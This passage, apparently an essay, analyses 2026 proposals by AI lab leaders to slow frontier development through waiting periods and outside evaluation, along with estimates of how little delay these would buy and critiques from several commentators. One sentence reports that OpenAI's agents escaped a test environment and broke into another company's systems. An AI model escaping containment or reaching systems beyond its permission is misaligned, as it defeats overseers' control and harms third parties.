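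Its appeal has since broadened greatly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for a way to slow down later, not for a change of pace now. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*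 (2026), OpenAI had paused parts of its development in August after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access employees have. The government could block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. In the meantime, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait and delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

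Two analyses estimate how much time this would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, looked at when AI could fully automate AI research, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, at when superintelligence would arrive:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Automated AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
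| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two". The two analyses aren't independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland, who works there, also wants a full pause and so has a reason to find smaller measures inadequate. But the model would have to be wrong by a large factor for a 14-day wait at one company to count as the decent slowdown that Grace guessed would follow from convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders. Several of them now say they are convinced,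 but the result so far has been modest.

Häggström (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026) objects that the plan is like driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing only from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Beijing warns about AI's dangers but dismissed the American calls to slow down (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). Thorbecke (*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026) writes that Beijing sees these calls as an attempt to hold China back. Each side's view suits its position, since a freeze is more attractive to whoever is ahead.

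Views on whether a pause is desirable also tend to match views on whether it is feasible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants one and thinks it worth trying to negotiate. Desirability and feasibility are separate questions, so it would be reassuring to meet more people who answered yes to one and no to the other. Still, someone who thinks a pause is undesirable has little reason to look for ways to achieve one, so some link is natural even without bias.

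Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much, which is a reason to doubt that it was a costly commitment.

The exchange also shows how hard it is to state an opponent's case. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposals at length, but he also attributes to him the view that the risks can become very small without international coordination, though he concedes that Amodei never says this. Amodei could object that the September plan included coordination with China as one of its three steps.

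Agreement across unlike groups weakens as soon as it would require them to give something up. Qing Yuan warns of a threat to human survival but doesn't call for slowing down. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting gives little further detail. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears Americans argue that the US can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them admit that they aren't experts on China. Grace pointed out that if the argument were right, China would be in an excellent position to propose a joint slowdown, because the US would accept.

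Anyone who in 2022 dismissed an agreed slowdown because hardly anybody wanted one should now consider it more likely, since the people who would have to carry it out have begun to ask for it. The increase should be largest for modest measures, such as waiting periods and outside evaluators, and much smaller for a delay of a year or more, which would probably need an agreement with China. A second company adopting a waiting period, a law requiring one, or a US–China text that includes an actual limit on development would be better evidence than another open letter.
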